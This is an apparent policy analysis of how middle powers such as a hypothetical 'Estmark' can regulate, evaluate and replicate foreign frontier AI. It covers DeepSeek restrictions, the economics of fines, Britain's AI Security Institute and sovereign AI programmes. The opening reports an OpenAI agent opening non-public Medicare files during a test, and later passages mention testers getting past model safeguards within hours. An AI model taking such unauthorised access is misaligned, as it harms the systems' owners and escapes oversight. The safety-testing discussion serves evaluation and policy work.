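Australia had no such law when, on 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The government learned of this 84 days later, on 10 September, and a parliamentary hearing followed on 6 October.

A committee hearing can embarrass a company and put its explanations on the public record, but the committee cannot impose a fine and has no practical way to compel a witness who stays abroad to testify. Ordinary computer-crime law is also hard to apply, because it usually requires that a person meant to gain access, and there may be no such person when a test goes wrong.

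A reporting duty would have helped only if OpenAI learned of the incident early enough. The EU's Code gives a developer at most 15 days to report a serious incident after becoming aware of it. If OpenAI knew in June, the Australian government could have heard more than two months sooner under such a rule. If OpenAI found out in September, the rule would have made no difference, and Australia would have needed to require developers to monitor what their agents do during tests. In either case, the government might have found out sooner with better logs on the portal itself, which it could have kept without OpenAI's cooperation.

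### The restrictions on DeepSeek

When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, governments had to deal with a popular foreign service whose developer had not prepared for their laws. They used existing rules, mostly those on data protection and the security of government systems.

Italy's data-protection authority asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected and where it kept them. DeepSeek answered that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority called the answer wholly insufficient, and on 30 January it ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. The app had already disappeared from Italian app stores. But when Italy's competition authority later opened a case about poor warnings that the chatbot could invent facts, DeepSeek offered commitments. The authority made them binding and closed the case in January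 2026.

South Korea got a quicker result from DeepSeek, which in February 2025 appointed a local representative, admitted that it had partly neglected Korean privacy law and suspended new downloads of its app. The regulator found that DeepSeek had sent user data to companies abroad without consent. Downloads resumed on 28 April, after a ten-week suspension, once the company had revised its privacy policy. During the suspension, people who already had the app could still use it, and anyone could use the website.

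Germany tried to enforce its rules through the app stores. In June 2025 Berlin's data-protection commissioner reported DeepSeek's app to Apple and Google as unlawful, after the Chinese company ignored a request to remove it or make its data transfers lawful. This was sensible, because Apple and Google both have a large business in Germany to protect, but it left the decision about whether Germans could download the app to two American companies.

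The simplest course is to bar the developer's products from government devices, as Taiwan and Australia did with DeepSeek in early February 2025. The developer doesn't have to cooperate with such a ban and can't obstruct it. But the ban also gives the developer little reason to change, especially if the government was never going to be a customer.

None of these measures dealt with what the model could do. DeepSeek had published R1's parameters, and within days Microsoft and Amazon were offering the model on their cloud services. A company in Milan could use R1 through them without sending any data to China, which addressed much of the privacy objection. If the objection had been that R1 helped people write malware, the Italian order would have done almost nothing to prevent that.

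### When a fine makes a developer leave

Suppose the largest developer in Estmark has a worldwide turnover of $20 billion, including $200 million in Estmark, and a margin of 40 percent. A fine of 3 percent of worldwide turnover would be $600 million, while the developer's yearly margin in Estmark is $80 million. If it expects to pay the fine, it may well leave. In a country where its yearly revenue was $4 billion, its margin would be $1.6 billion and the same fine would take about four and a half months of it, so the developer would have reason to stay. Estmark could instead threaten a fine of 3 percent of local revenue, which would be more believable but would amount to only $6 million.

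These figures assume that the margin is the same in every market and that the developer would lose all of it by leaving. They also assume that leaving ends its liability, that no other country reacts, and that the regulator always detects a breach and fines it once a year. A one-off fine of $600 million would equal seven and a half years of the developer's margin in Estmark, so a patient developer might pay it to stay if it trusted Estmark not to fine it again.

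A developer can also obey, and whether it does depends on what obeying costs. On the same assumptions, its cheapest choice in a given year would be:

| Yearly cost of obeying | Estmark, $6 million fine | Estmark, $600 million fine | $4 billion market, $600 million fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | Obey | Obey | Obey |
| $50 million | Pay the fine | Obey | Obey |
| $150 million | Pay the fine | Leave | Obey |

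The large fine makes disobeying too expensive, so the developer must either obey or leave. It leaves if obeying costs more than the $80 million it earns in Estmark. Estmark could therefore enforce a demand for documents, but not a demand for a different training run, which would cost the developer more than that. The larger market could probably enforce both.

Estmark's large fine could also drive out developers that try to obey, because companies make mistakes. If such a developer still saw more than a 13 percent chance each year of a $600 million fine for negligence, leaving would be cheaper. The small fine could be too weak to make developers comply. If Estmark caught only one breach in three, a $6 million fine would cost $2 million on average, so a developer would have no financial reason to spend $2 million on a report.

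A fine of 20 percent of local revenue, or $40 million, might suit Estmark better. It would cost the developer half its yearly margin but still leave it a reason to stay. Estmark would also have a fair chance of collecting the fine, because it could order local customers to withhold what they owe the developer.

### Leicht's argument against regulating from outside

Leicht thinks outside states should mostly stop trying to constrain foreign developers through domestic law. He calls the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code a very effective tool, but argues that enforcement will fail once it becomes a real burden, because the developer can turn to the US administration for help and use its own economic weight. He also doubts that the EU's transparency duties add enough to California's to have been worth the effort.

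Leicht expects this to get harder with time. A law that uses a consumer market to change how foreign companies behave works best on the first attempt, when officials can negotiate it quietly and companies have built their compliance systems before opponents organise. The GDPR had that advantage. AI now concerns presidents and voters, and the US government watches closely who regulates American companies. Leicht does not expect a Democratic administration to welcome European rules either.

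Leicht accepts that, legally, these laws set conditions for entering a market and do not regulate development. But where the Brussels effect works, a condition of entry becomes a rule about development in practice, and he thinks Washington will treat it as one. He adds that a country that regulates development uses its limited leverage over the United States for a benefit that goes mostly to the rest of the world. This may be his best point for Estmark, which would bear the consequences of the dispute alone, even though a safer training run would protect everyone.

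The calculation above supports the usual reply that the EU, with about 450 million people, is too big for a developer to abandon. But that reply does not address Leicht's point about governments. A tariff also falls on European cars and medicines, so exporters who have nothing to do with AI will ask the Commission to back down. CERRE counts a state as having control over AI only if it is both willing and able to use it. Market size gives the EU much of the ability, but trade pressure can reduce its willingness.

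After events since August, Leicht's claim that such laws don't really work looks too strong where information is concerned. He wrote before the first binding requests, which two leading American developers answered within weeks while the US president was threatening tariffs. His narrower prediction, that enforcement will give way when it becomes burdensome, is untested. An EU order to delay a model, or to change how a developer trains it, would be the first proper test.

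The Medicare incident also weakens his comparison with California. Under SB 53, developers report to Californian officials, and a break-in that injured nobody would probably not have been reportable. An Australian minister needed a legal right to be told about it, and no American law provided one.

Schwab and colleagues argue instead that a state can close many of the gaps in its own rules without waiting for an international agreement on which capabilities to ban. Most of the binding instruments they found do not define general-purpose AI, and the prohibitions mostly address what a person does with a system, so they can be enforced only after harm occurs. They also found no duty to report near misses, no way to add up related incidents that are each too small to count, and no way to raise an alarm on the grounds that a harm would be irreversible.

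A parliament could fix most of these without asking Washington, and Leicht would have little reason to object, since many of the fixes bind hospitals, banks and public bodies at home. Estmark could require its health service to log visits by automated agents and report suspicious ones, then combine the reports to check for similar incidents elsewhere. This would have given it a chance of noticing a break-in like the Australian one within days, though it might still have needed the developer to say whose agent it was.

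## Replicating oversight with a national evaluation body

A government that requires safety documents still relies on what the developer chose to measure. An evaluation body, a public institute that tests models for dangerous capabilities, gives officials their own findings. Replicating such a body costs far less than replicating a frontier model. The United Kingdom has the best-funded one, but its testers lost early access to at least one American model in September 2026. They had no legal right to that access, so ministers had to negotiate.

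### What a testing body needs

The staff have to understand both how models work and the danger they are testing for, so a team that tests whether a model can help with biological weapons needs biologists as well as programmers. They also need secure computing. For a closed model, the testers connect to the developer's servers from machines that protect the unreleased model and any dangerous answers it gives. The institute has to run an open-weight model on chips it owns or rents.

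Access before release matters because the developer can still change the model before customers and criminals can use it. Testing a version with its safeguards switched off shows what the model can do, while testing the version on sale shows what a user could get out of it. Testers who see only the version on sale may wrongly conclude that the model lacks a capability when its safeguards are blocking it.

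The institute should choose what to test, since a developer that chooses the tests can avoid the ones it might do badly on. Before it has any results, the institute should also set rules for who sees them, how long the developer has to fix a flaw before publication, and what happens if the developer disagrees. Otherwise it will have to negotiate these terms after every bad result, with a company that can refuse access next time.

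### Britain's AI Security Institute

The UK founded its AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in November 2023. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report reprinted by The Indian Express, states that the institute had about 100 employees in May 2026, drawn from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. The same report puts its government backing at £360 million, or about $480 million. Mint's *AI oversight* gives an annual budget of about £66 million. That is about £660,000 per employee, far more than civil-service pay, so a large share must go on things other than pay, such as computing and research grants.

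The AI Security Institute describes itself as a directorate of the government's science department. It has no statute of its own, so a minister could reorganise it without asking Parliament. It also cannot compel developers to hand over models, and relies for access on voluntary agreements that began at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023. Computer Weekly reported in 2024 that MPs were worried by accounts that the institute could not get some models before release. Access later improved, and the institute now also has a research agreement with Google DeepMind.

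In a typical safeguards test, staff at Britain's national evaluation body try to get a model to give answers it should refuse. They have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have tested. They send their findings to the developer, publish some of their research and work with Britain's security agencies.

### Smaller institutes and the international network

Canada's institute opened in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, or about US$7 million a year, roughly a twelfth of the British figure. Part of the money pays for academic research and part for projects that the government chooses. This is enough to develop testing methods and join other countries' tests, but not to examine every major model before release. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that the American centre, CAISI, now renamed the Center for Advancing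 Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, gets about $10 million a year. It can manage on a small budget partly because the developers are American and the US government has other ways to influence them.

Ten members, including Japan, Kenya, Singapore and the EU, launched an international network of these bodies in November 2024. In late 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. Members compare methods and run joint tests, including one led by Singapore on how models behave in languages other than English. The network cannot require companies to provide a model, and each institute has to arrange its own early access.

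Britain offered more on 30 November 2026, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham said he was opening up the institute's "capabilities and expertise" to other countries. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says the institute will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham did not set out terms, so a government that accepts the offer may get training and advice but no results from unreleased models.

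### How Britain lost early access and got it back

In April 2026 Anthropic gave UK AISI early access to its Mythos model. No other government body outside the United States had early access. The institute released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

Anthropic launched the successor, Mythos 5.1, on 1 September without letting the institute test it first, although similar American bodies had access. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* calls this the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had the model. He added that his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

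On 24 September Politico reported a wider restriction. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* relays its report that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from the British institute until the US government had tested them. A senior American official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

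It is unclear from the published accounts whether the policy covered every new model. If it did, American agencies must have finished with Astra in time for the British to test it too. It is also unclear whether the request explains what happened to Mythos 5.1. Mint suggests that Anthropic was following the request, but Politico's report came more than three weeks after the launch, and Anthropic may have made its own decision first.

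The American official's reason was that Washington wanted to secure its own systems before partners saw the models. The worry is reasonable, because a model good at finding flaws could reveal unknown weaknesses in American government software, and UK AISI works with British intelligence. Estmark would have the same worry about the NSA's tests. But a request to wait can have the same effect as a refusal. If American testing took 30 days and the developer released the model on day 31, the British would have one day for their own tests.

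British ministers lobbied for a change at the United Nations in New York and at a meeting of AI developers that King Charles hosted in Scotland. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) summarises the report, which covered unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The next day the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation of models.

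Narayan named only one of the models, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, so it is unclear whether the institute ever got access to Mythos 5.1. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, ministers never confirmed that they had lost access more widely. When a reporter asked Narayan how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

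The interruption lasted just under six weeks, counting from the launch of Mythos 5.1 to Narayan's speech. Britain had the world's best-funded testing body, a close alliance with the United States and a king willing to host the executives. Estmark would have had none of these advantages. The reports of the reversal mention only Britain.

### Testing Kimi K3 without permission

Once an open-weight model's parameters are public, neither the White House nor the developer can stop a foreign government from testing it. Its evaluation institute can repeat tests on its own machines as often as it likes, without the developer watching, and can check how the model behaves with its safeguards removed. Another country's institute can repeat the work on an identical copy.

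The assessment of Kimi K3 that UK AISI and its American counterpart published on 23 July 2026 is a good example. The testers measured the model's cyber capabilities in two ways:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark on exploiting software flaws | 32 percent | 24 percent for the previous best open-weight model |
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 for the leading American models |

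Kimi K3 completed one of the ten attempts. If the average covers all ten, the other nine ended at around step 15 on average, slightly less than halfway.

One success in ten attempts is weak evidence about the true success rate, since the 95 percent confidence interval runs from below 1 percent to about 45 percent. Even a low rate may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. If the rate is 10 percent and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 65 percent. These odds don't carry over directly to a real network, which might have defenders who notice the first failure, or weaker security than the simulated one.

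The evidence for the lead over other open-weight models comes from a single benchmark. A model can do unusually well on one set of problems because its training happened to include similar ones, and a second benchmark might have shown a smaller gap or none.

Kimi K3 has weak safeguards, but stronger ones might not have helped for long, because a user with a copy of the parameters can retrain the model to ignore them. An American developer, by contrast, can refuse a request or close an account. A criminal may therefore find Kimi K3 more useful, even though the American models' higher score shows that they are more capable.

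This kind of test comes late, because an outside institute gets the parameters only when everyone else does. The institute can then only warn people and help them prepare. The warning is still useful for cyber capabilities, since AISI found that two other recent open-weight models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier.

### What testing buys

The best evidence that a national evaluation body can influence foreign developers is that it can get them to fix flaws in their models. In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit UK AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that British testers had sent it more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, and that some led to engineering changes. More recently, the institute's staff broke through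 the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and got hacking advice from it. Xander Davies, who leads the team, says developers try to fix such problems and report back.

Safeguards have also become harder to break. CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance* reports the institute's finding that its testers needed hours, up from minutes, to find a general way around a model's safety rules. They could still get past the safeguards of every system they tested. It is hard to know how much of the improvement is due to the institute, because developers employ their own testers and would have fixed some of these flaws anyway.

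A fix to a closed model protects all of its users, so Estmark already benefits from British testing without paying for it. This weakens the case for every country to build its own version of UK AISI. The tenth institute to test a model will mostly find what the first nine found, unless it tests something they did not, such as the model's performance in the local language or in the software that local hospitals use.

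The value of these evaluations for national defence is plausible but unproven. British officials learned from early findings on Mythos what attackers might soon be able to do, and security experts cited the findings widely, but someone still has to repair the vulnerable systems. Narayan said in October that two government pilots had used frontier AI to help find and fix more than a thousand potential vulnerabilities, and that a central monitoring service had cut the time taken to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight. In late November an attack still forced parts of the Department for Work and Pensions offline, and Burnham said that AI tools had enabled it.

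Testing has won Britain attention abroad. By May 2026 the Trump administration was considering model-vetting rules that resembled the British approach. In November the institute wrote to Burnham that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham used the institute's warnings to argue for a G20 agreement on AI in 2027. It is unclear whether this will change anyone's conduct. Trump had already called worldwide regulation of AI a "globalist scheme", and the G20 leaders will not meet under Burnham until November 2027.

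### Independence, and the power to act

An institute that depends on developers for access has a reason not to upset them. Some of its staff came from technology companies and may want to go back. UK AISI doesn't seem to have become lenient so far, given what it has published about the gaps in every leading model and what it told Burnham. But outsiders cannot rule out that it has toned down some of the findings it keeps private.

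The institute could also come under pressure from its own government. Ministers who want American investment, or who have just persuaded the White House to restore access, may want to delay a damaging report on an American model. A statute giving the institute's director the right to publish would help protect it from ministers, but would protect it less from developers, which could still stop cooperating.

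The institute also cannot act on what it finds. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a November report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, notes that the institute "is not a regulator" and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when official and company assessments differ. If a developer wanted to release a model that the institute's staff thought was too dangerous, the staff could warn ministers but could not stop the release. The committee found that the government also lacks adequate powers to stop it.

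### British plans for legislation

In its reply to the 2024 report by MPs, the government promised to address part of this with binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models and a statutory footing for the institute, according to Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. By November 2026 it had delivered neither.

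Narayan's October speech was more cautious. He said ministers would "legislate wherever necessary" and would look at using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the House of Lords, to require reports of serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research organisation, replied that this brought "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that she also thought the reporting duty might fall only on the hospitals and power companies that an AI agent attacked.

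The House of Commons select committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. The bill would create a regulator separate from UK AISI, with powers to require independent checks of safety claims, pause high-risk training, delay or prohibit a release, and suspend a service, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. UK AISI would supply the regulator with technical evidence. A developer's engineers may speak more freely to testers who cannot fine them, but the regulator may get the evidence second-hand or too late to use.

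Burnham's announcement on 30 November, twelve days after the committee reported, included no such bill and gave the institute no new powers. He promised a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and asked developers to work with the institute on standards. The Budget had put another £500 million towards cyber defence, testing frontier AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, but the government did not say how much the institute would get.

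A legal right to test models might not have prevented the September interruption. A British law could have given the developers a respectable reason to decline the White House's request. But if Washington had issued a binding export order, as it did in June, a developer would have faced contradictory orders from two governments and would almost certainly have obeyed its own. Britain could then have blocked the sale of the model, but that would have hurt British customers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest another approach, which is for the institute to prove its worth beyond its relationships with frontier developers.

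### A testing body for Estmark

UK AISI's yearly budget is about $88 million at the exchange rate in the New York Times report, or nearly 18 percent of what Estmark's government spends on AI. A team of 15 with the same budget per head would cost $13.2 million a year, or 2.6 percent of that spending.

Suppose that a full test takes five people six weeks. With 45 working weeks a year, three teams of five could complete about 22 tests. That is enough to examine each of the roughly eighteen models above 10^25 operations once, with four tests left over for updates. It is less than it sounds, since developers update their models often and the count of eighteen is probably too low. Some of the 15 would also have to run the computers and talk to ministers. Estmark should therefore choose its tests carefully, and what it can do with each depends on the kind of model:

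| Model | Whose agreement Estmark needs | What it can do about a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Closed, before release | The developer's, and possibly Washington's | Ask for a fix while the developer can still make one easily |
| Closed, after release | The developer's in practice, since it can close the testers' accounts | Refuse to buy the model, and warn local users |
| Open-weight | Nobody's | Warn local users and strengthen their defences |

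Open-weight models are the sensible place to start. Estmark could run them against copies of its own hospital and government systems, which no foreign institute will do for it. Next it could check how the closed models it already buys behave in Estmark's language, and write permission for this into the contracts. Estmark could save some work by using the British institute's testing tools, which AI safety non-profits around the world have adopted.

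Early access to closed models should come last. Estmark could ask for it, but a developer with limited time for outside testers will probably give the British priority. Joining the international network and asking the British for a summary of their findings would take fewer resources, although they may not be free to share what a developer told them in confidence.

The team's results would matter more if Estmark tied them to purchasing. Its government could bar ministries and hospitals from buying a model that fails a published test until the developer fixes the flaw or a minister signs a waiver. This would give the testers some influence without creating a new regulator. It would also put them under pressure, because a failed test of the model behind the cyber-defence tool could leave the country without that tool for the 40 days needed to replace it.

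## Replicating capability with domestic models and computing

A testing team can tell Estmark's government what a foreign model can do, but it cannot keep the model running if the US government orders the supplier to withdraw it. The country needs its own models and computers to protect against that. Politicians call this "sovereign AI", a term that covers three projects with very different costs. The figures below are rough estimates by Woodward and Rogoyski.

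| Undertaking | What the state gets | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training a frontier model | A model as good as the leaders', until their next release | $3 billion to $5 billion for one cluster of chips |
| Adapting an open-weight model | A model that works well in the national language or a special field | Less than $10 million per model |
| Running models on domestic computers (inference) | A service that no foreign company can switch off | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars |

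### What a frontier model costs to train

Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024), working with the research group Epoch AI, estimated that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Epoch AI's figure for growth since 2020 is a factor of 3.5 a year. If the slower trend continues, a single training run will cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

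These figures are "amortised", which means they include only a share of the chips' price, based on how much of the chips' working life the training run uses. If a developer trains for three months on chips that last four years, the figure includes a sixteenth of their price. This is why estimates for a 2026 run are in the hundreds of millions of dollars, while the cluster used for it costs billions. A government could rent the chips instead, but few companies could supply that many, and most of those are American.

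Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips would cost $3 billion to $5 billion and need 130 to 180 megawatts of power. They also estimate that a one-gigawatt data centre would cost almost $40 billion, which implies $5 billion to $7 billion for the same cluster. The second estimate may be higher because it includes more of the building and the power supply. Estmark's entire AI budget over five years is $2.5 billion, which is too little on either estimate.

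Energy makes up only 2 to 6 percent of the cost of developing a model, so the price of electricity matters less than how soon a site can get it. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) used a financial model of data centres to find that the wait for power affects returns more than energy prices or tax breaks do. It estimates that a one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt American site more than $500 million over its life, which is more than Estmark spends on AI in a year. The leaders also keep building while others wait for a grid connection. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the record for power capacity in a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that rate, the record would grow about twelvefold during a three-year wait to connect Estmark's cluster.

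Research staff account for another quarter to half of the cost of development, and few people have done this work. The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* is more hopeful, noting that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers "originate from or work in" countries other than the United States and China. That wording would include a Canadian who works at OpenAI, so the 87 are people a project might try to recruit, and the figure is little evidence of who would join.

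Anthropic's spending shows how quickly the opportunity to replicate frontier capability passed. Epoch AI estimates that the company spent $433 million on computing in 2023, less than Estmark's annual budget for AI. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, it spent nearly $10 billion, about 20 years of that budget.

### Why a fixed capability gets cheaper

Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given quality halves about every eight months as researchers find more efficient methods. Better chips reduce the cost further. A model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 would cost less than $10 million to reproduce in 2026.

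Suppose that today's best model cost $400 million to train. After two years, the cost of training an equally good one would have halved three times, to about $50 million, which Estmark could afford. But the leading companies use the same improvements and also raise their spending. If the cost of a frontier run kept growing at 2.4 to 3.5 times a year, the best model would by then cost $2.3 billion to $4.9 billion to train. Estmark would have a model as good as today's best, but attackers and competitors could use a much better one.

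The $50 million estimate is also low, because it covers one successful run and leaves out the failed experiments before it. Frontier developers don't publish all their methods, so a new team would have to rediscover some of them or hire people who know them.

Growth at the frontier could slow, because training cannot take a growing share of the chip supply forever. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the computing used to train frontier language models is growing fivefold a year, while the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold. A slowdown would make catching up less expensive, but a country that started now would still have to pay for the growth that has already happened.

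### Leicht's moonshot and the ECFR's club

If no single outside state can afford to build a frontier model, several might be able to do so together. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026), written in the week after Fable 5 went offline, is the most detailed plan for this. Leicht argues that a state has to own a frontier model if the best models give their owners a decisive advantage and allies can't rely on the United States for access. In that case, he considers cheaper programmes "sovereignty theatre". He doubts both premises but thinks the evidence for them is growing.

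In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Leicht put the price at about $500 billion over four years and set out what the project would need:

- Every government pays in on the first day and cannot get its money back, so that the United States gains less by tempting one member to leave.
- The money funds a company that works exactly like an existing frontier developer and hires its engineers from them.
- Each government names one person to deal with the company, and otherwise leaves it alone.
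- The company gets about three million of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips, which the US government could block.
- Its engineers have American coding agents at the start, because they would work much more slowly without them.

At Woodward and Rogoyski's prices, three million chips and the buildings to house them would cost between $90 billion and $220 billion. The rest of the budget would presumably pay for staff, electricity and newer chips. At $125 billion a year, the project would spend about three times what Anthropic now spends on computing. But Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year and at that rate would overtake the project's in ten months. Leicht expects the project's cost to rise by at least $100 billion for every six months of delay, so the proposed budget could become too small while governments were still negotiating it.

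Leicht would start with the EU, Canada and Australia, since Britain, Japan and South Korea probably value their own arrangements with Washington too much to join. If Estmark joined those three and members split the cost by population, Estmark would pay about $19 billion, or 37 years of its AI budget. Leicht doesn't expect the project to happen, and for now he prefers that allies supply what the American industry needs in return for access.

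guywj, in *The Future’s Not Set*, replies that the same governments could first pool their control over chipmaking equipment, memory and energy, and bargain with it. That would cost far less, although, as guywj concedes, either coalition would fail if the United States made separate deals with its members.

*Capability club*, a paper from the think tank European Council on Foreign Relations, makes a more modest proposal for an EU-led club of middle powers that would do joint research and share their computers. The club would pursue approaches different from the American developers', such as AI for robotics. France and Germany announced a Frontier AI Initiative of this kind in November 2025, and the Centre for Future Generations' paper *Frontier AI Initiative* suggests bringing in Canadian, Swiss and British partners.

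The club's weakness is that a breakthrough may still need a very large computing cluster. ECFR accepts that even a cheaper approach would improve with more computing. The largest shared resource it mentions is the EU's €20 billion plan for "gigafactories", which is less than a twentieth of Leicht's budget. Leicht harshly criticises subsidies for speculative research because he expects it to produce results only after the American developers have won. His criticism depends on that forecast, and if progress with current methods stalls, the club would have been a better use of money than the moonshot.

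Analysts also disagree about whether pooling resources could ever be enough. The Paris Peace Forum's blueprint says a coordinated group can still afford to train frontier models, though not for long, while Brookings thinks no coalition of middle powers can match American spending. Both may be right, because the blueprint refers to training costs and Brookings to all the capital that the largest American companies invest. A coalition could probably pay for one frontier model but then struggle to pay for its successors, or for the data centres needed to serve millions of customers.

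### The record of joint projects

Airbus is supporters' favourite precedent. *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) is named after it, and Leicht mentions it as a smaller bet of the same kind. French and German companies founded the consortium in 1970, a year after the British government had pulled out. Britain returned as a partner in 1979, which supports Leicht's hope that reluctant countries would join a project that was going well. But Airbus did not deliver more aircraft in a year than Boeing until 2003. It could succeed slowly because an airliner sells for decades, whereas a frontier model may be out of date within a year. Galileo was also slow, beginning service in December 2016 after European governments approved it in 2002.

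Sharing computers, as ECFR suggests, has a better record on a small scale. Switzerland trained an open model called Apertus, and in 2025 a group of laboratories and cloud companies, including Amazon, agreed to run it for the public. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that a question to Apertus might be answered by a machine in Switzerland, Austria, Norway, Singapore or Australia. The arrangement works partly because little is at stake. A partner that leaves can keep its copy of the model, and the others lose only some computing capacity. Leicht's coalition would have to agree on who controls a single, very valuable model, and a partner that left could make the project fail.

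### What national programmes have built

Most governments have gone ahead alone. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index kept by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), lists 184 government-backed projects as of June 2026. According to CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), they span 67 countries and the EU, but ten countries account for about 90 percent of the disclosed investment, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan for nearly two-thirds.

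| Programme | Money | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | About $148 billion since the start of 2024, at home and abroad | Falcon, Jais and K2 Think open-weight models; plan for a five-gigawatt campus |
| EU | Target of €200 billion, including €20 billion for gigafactories | Four or five planned sites of about 100,000 chips each |
| Japan | Among the two largest disclosed totals | Domestic models and computing meant as a fallback |
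| South Korea | Amount not disclosed for its best-documented model | A.X K1, an open-weight model trained from scratch |
| India | Over $5.5 billion raised by its AI sector since 2024 | 38,000 shared chips; Sarvam and BharatGen language models |

The sums are hard to compare, and a large budget is poor evidence of how much computing a country has. CNAS warns that its totals mix money already spent with budgets, contracts and announcements. The UAE's $148 billion is a reported figure that includes investment in foreign companies. One Emirati project in the index, a government cloud in Abu Dhabi, has a budget of $3.54 billion and a little over 4,000 Nvidia chips. Those chips would cost perhaps $200 million at the cluster prices above, so most of the budget must pay for something else.

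*Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026) concludes that the UAE's efforts have not made it independent. The country reduced its use of Chinese technology under American pressure and came to rely on Washington instead. It gained bargaining power by hosting American supercomputers and investing in American companies.

All the EU's planned gigafactories together would have 400,000 to 500,000 chips, fewer than the about 550,000 already at Colossus 2, a single site run by Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. The EU would also import its chips, and European industry pays roughly twice the American price for electricity.

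South Korea's A.X K1 best shows what building a serious national model involves. A group of companies led by SK Telecom trained it on up to 1,536 Nvidia chips for 73 days and published the parameters under a licence that allows commercial use. That is at most 2.7 million chip-hours, or about $8 million if a chip rents for $3 an hour. Training took about 2 × 10^24 operations, according to a common rule of thumb based on the model's size and training data. This is a fiftieth of the threshold in South Korea's own AI law, so A.X K1 used far less computing than the models the law was written for.

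India has put more emphasis on use. The government supports Sarvam as a model for all 22 national languages, and rural patients use it through WhatsApp to get medical advice and book appointments. All the chips in the national pool come from American companies. In 2026 India also agreed to host an Emirati-funded supercomputer that will use American chips and operate under Indian data rules. Joshi calls this approach "managed interdependence". It gives India control over how people use the machine, but the US government could still deny India replacement chips.

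The French developer Mistral shows how far a private company outside the two leading countries can get. It has customers in the United States, and governments use its open-weight models as a base for their own. In September 2025 it raised €1.7 billion, with ASML as the largest investor. That was a very large sum for a European start-up, but it would pay for less than three weeks of computing at Anthropic's current rate. Mistral can survive below the frontier because many customers don't need the best model or would rather not buy an American one, but that doesn't show it could catch up.

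CNAS reports that about 40 percent of the national model projects it tracks now train from scratch, a new high, and that all of these models are far behind the frontier. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* adds that many national efforts lack clear funding and technical expertise. Some of the models are still useful. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus to translate confidential documents, a task it does better than a version of Meta's Llama.

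### How much foreign technology is inside

In April 2026, about 70 percent of the projects in the CNAS index disclosed a foreign partner. The share fell to 63 percent in the August edition because only about half of the new projects disclosed one. Four-fifths of the projects with a foreign partner have an American one, so American companies are involved in about half of all projects. Nvidia supplies chips to 45 percent of the infrastructure projects.

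The fall is weak evidence of growing independence, because the index counts only disclosed partners. For example, it lists only Korean partners for A.X K1, although the model was trained entirely on Nvidia chips. CNAS itself finds it hard to imagine a national computing project outside China being wholly independent of American technology in the near term.

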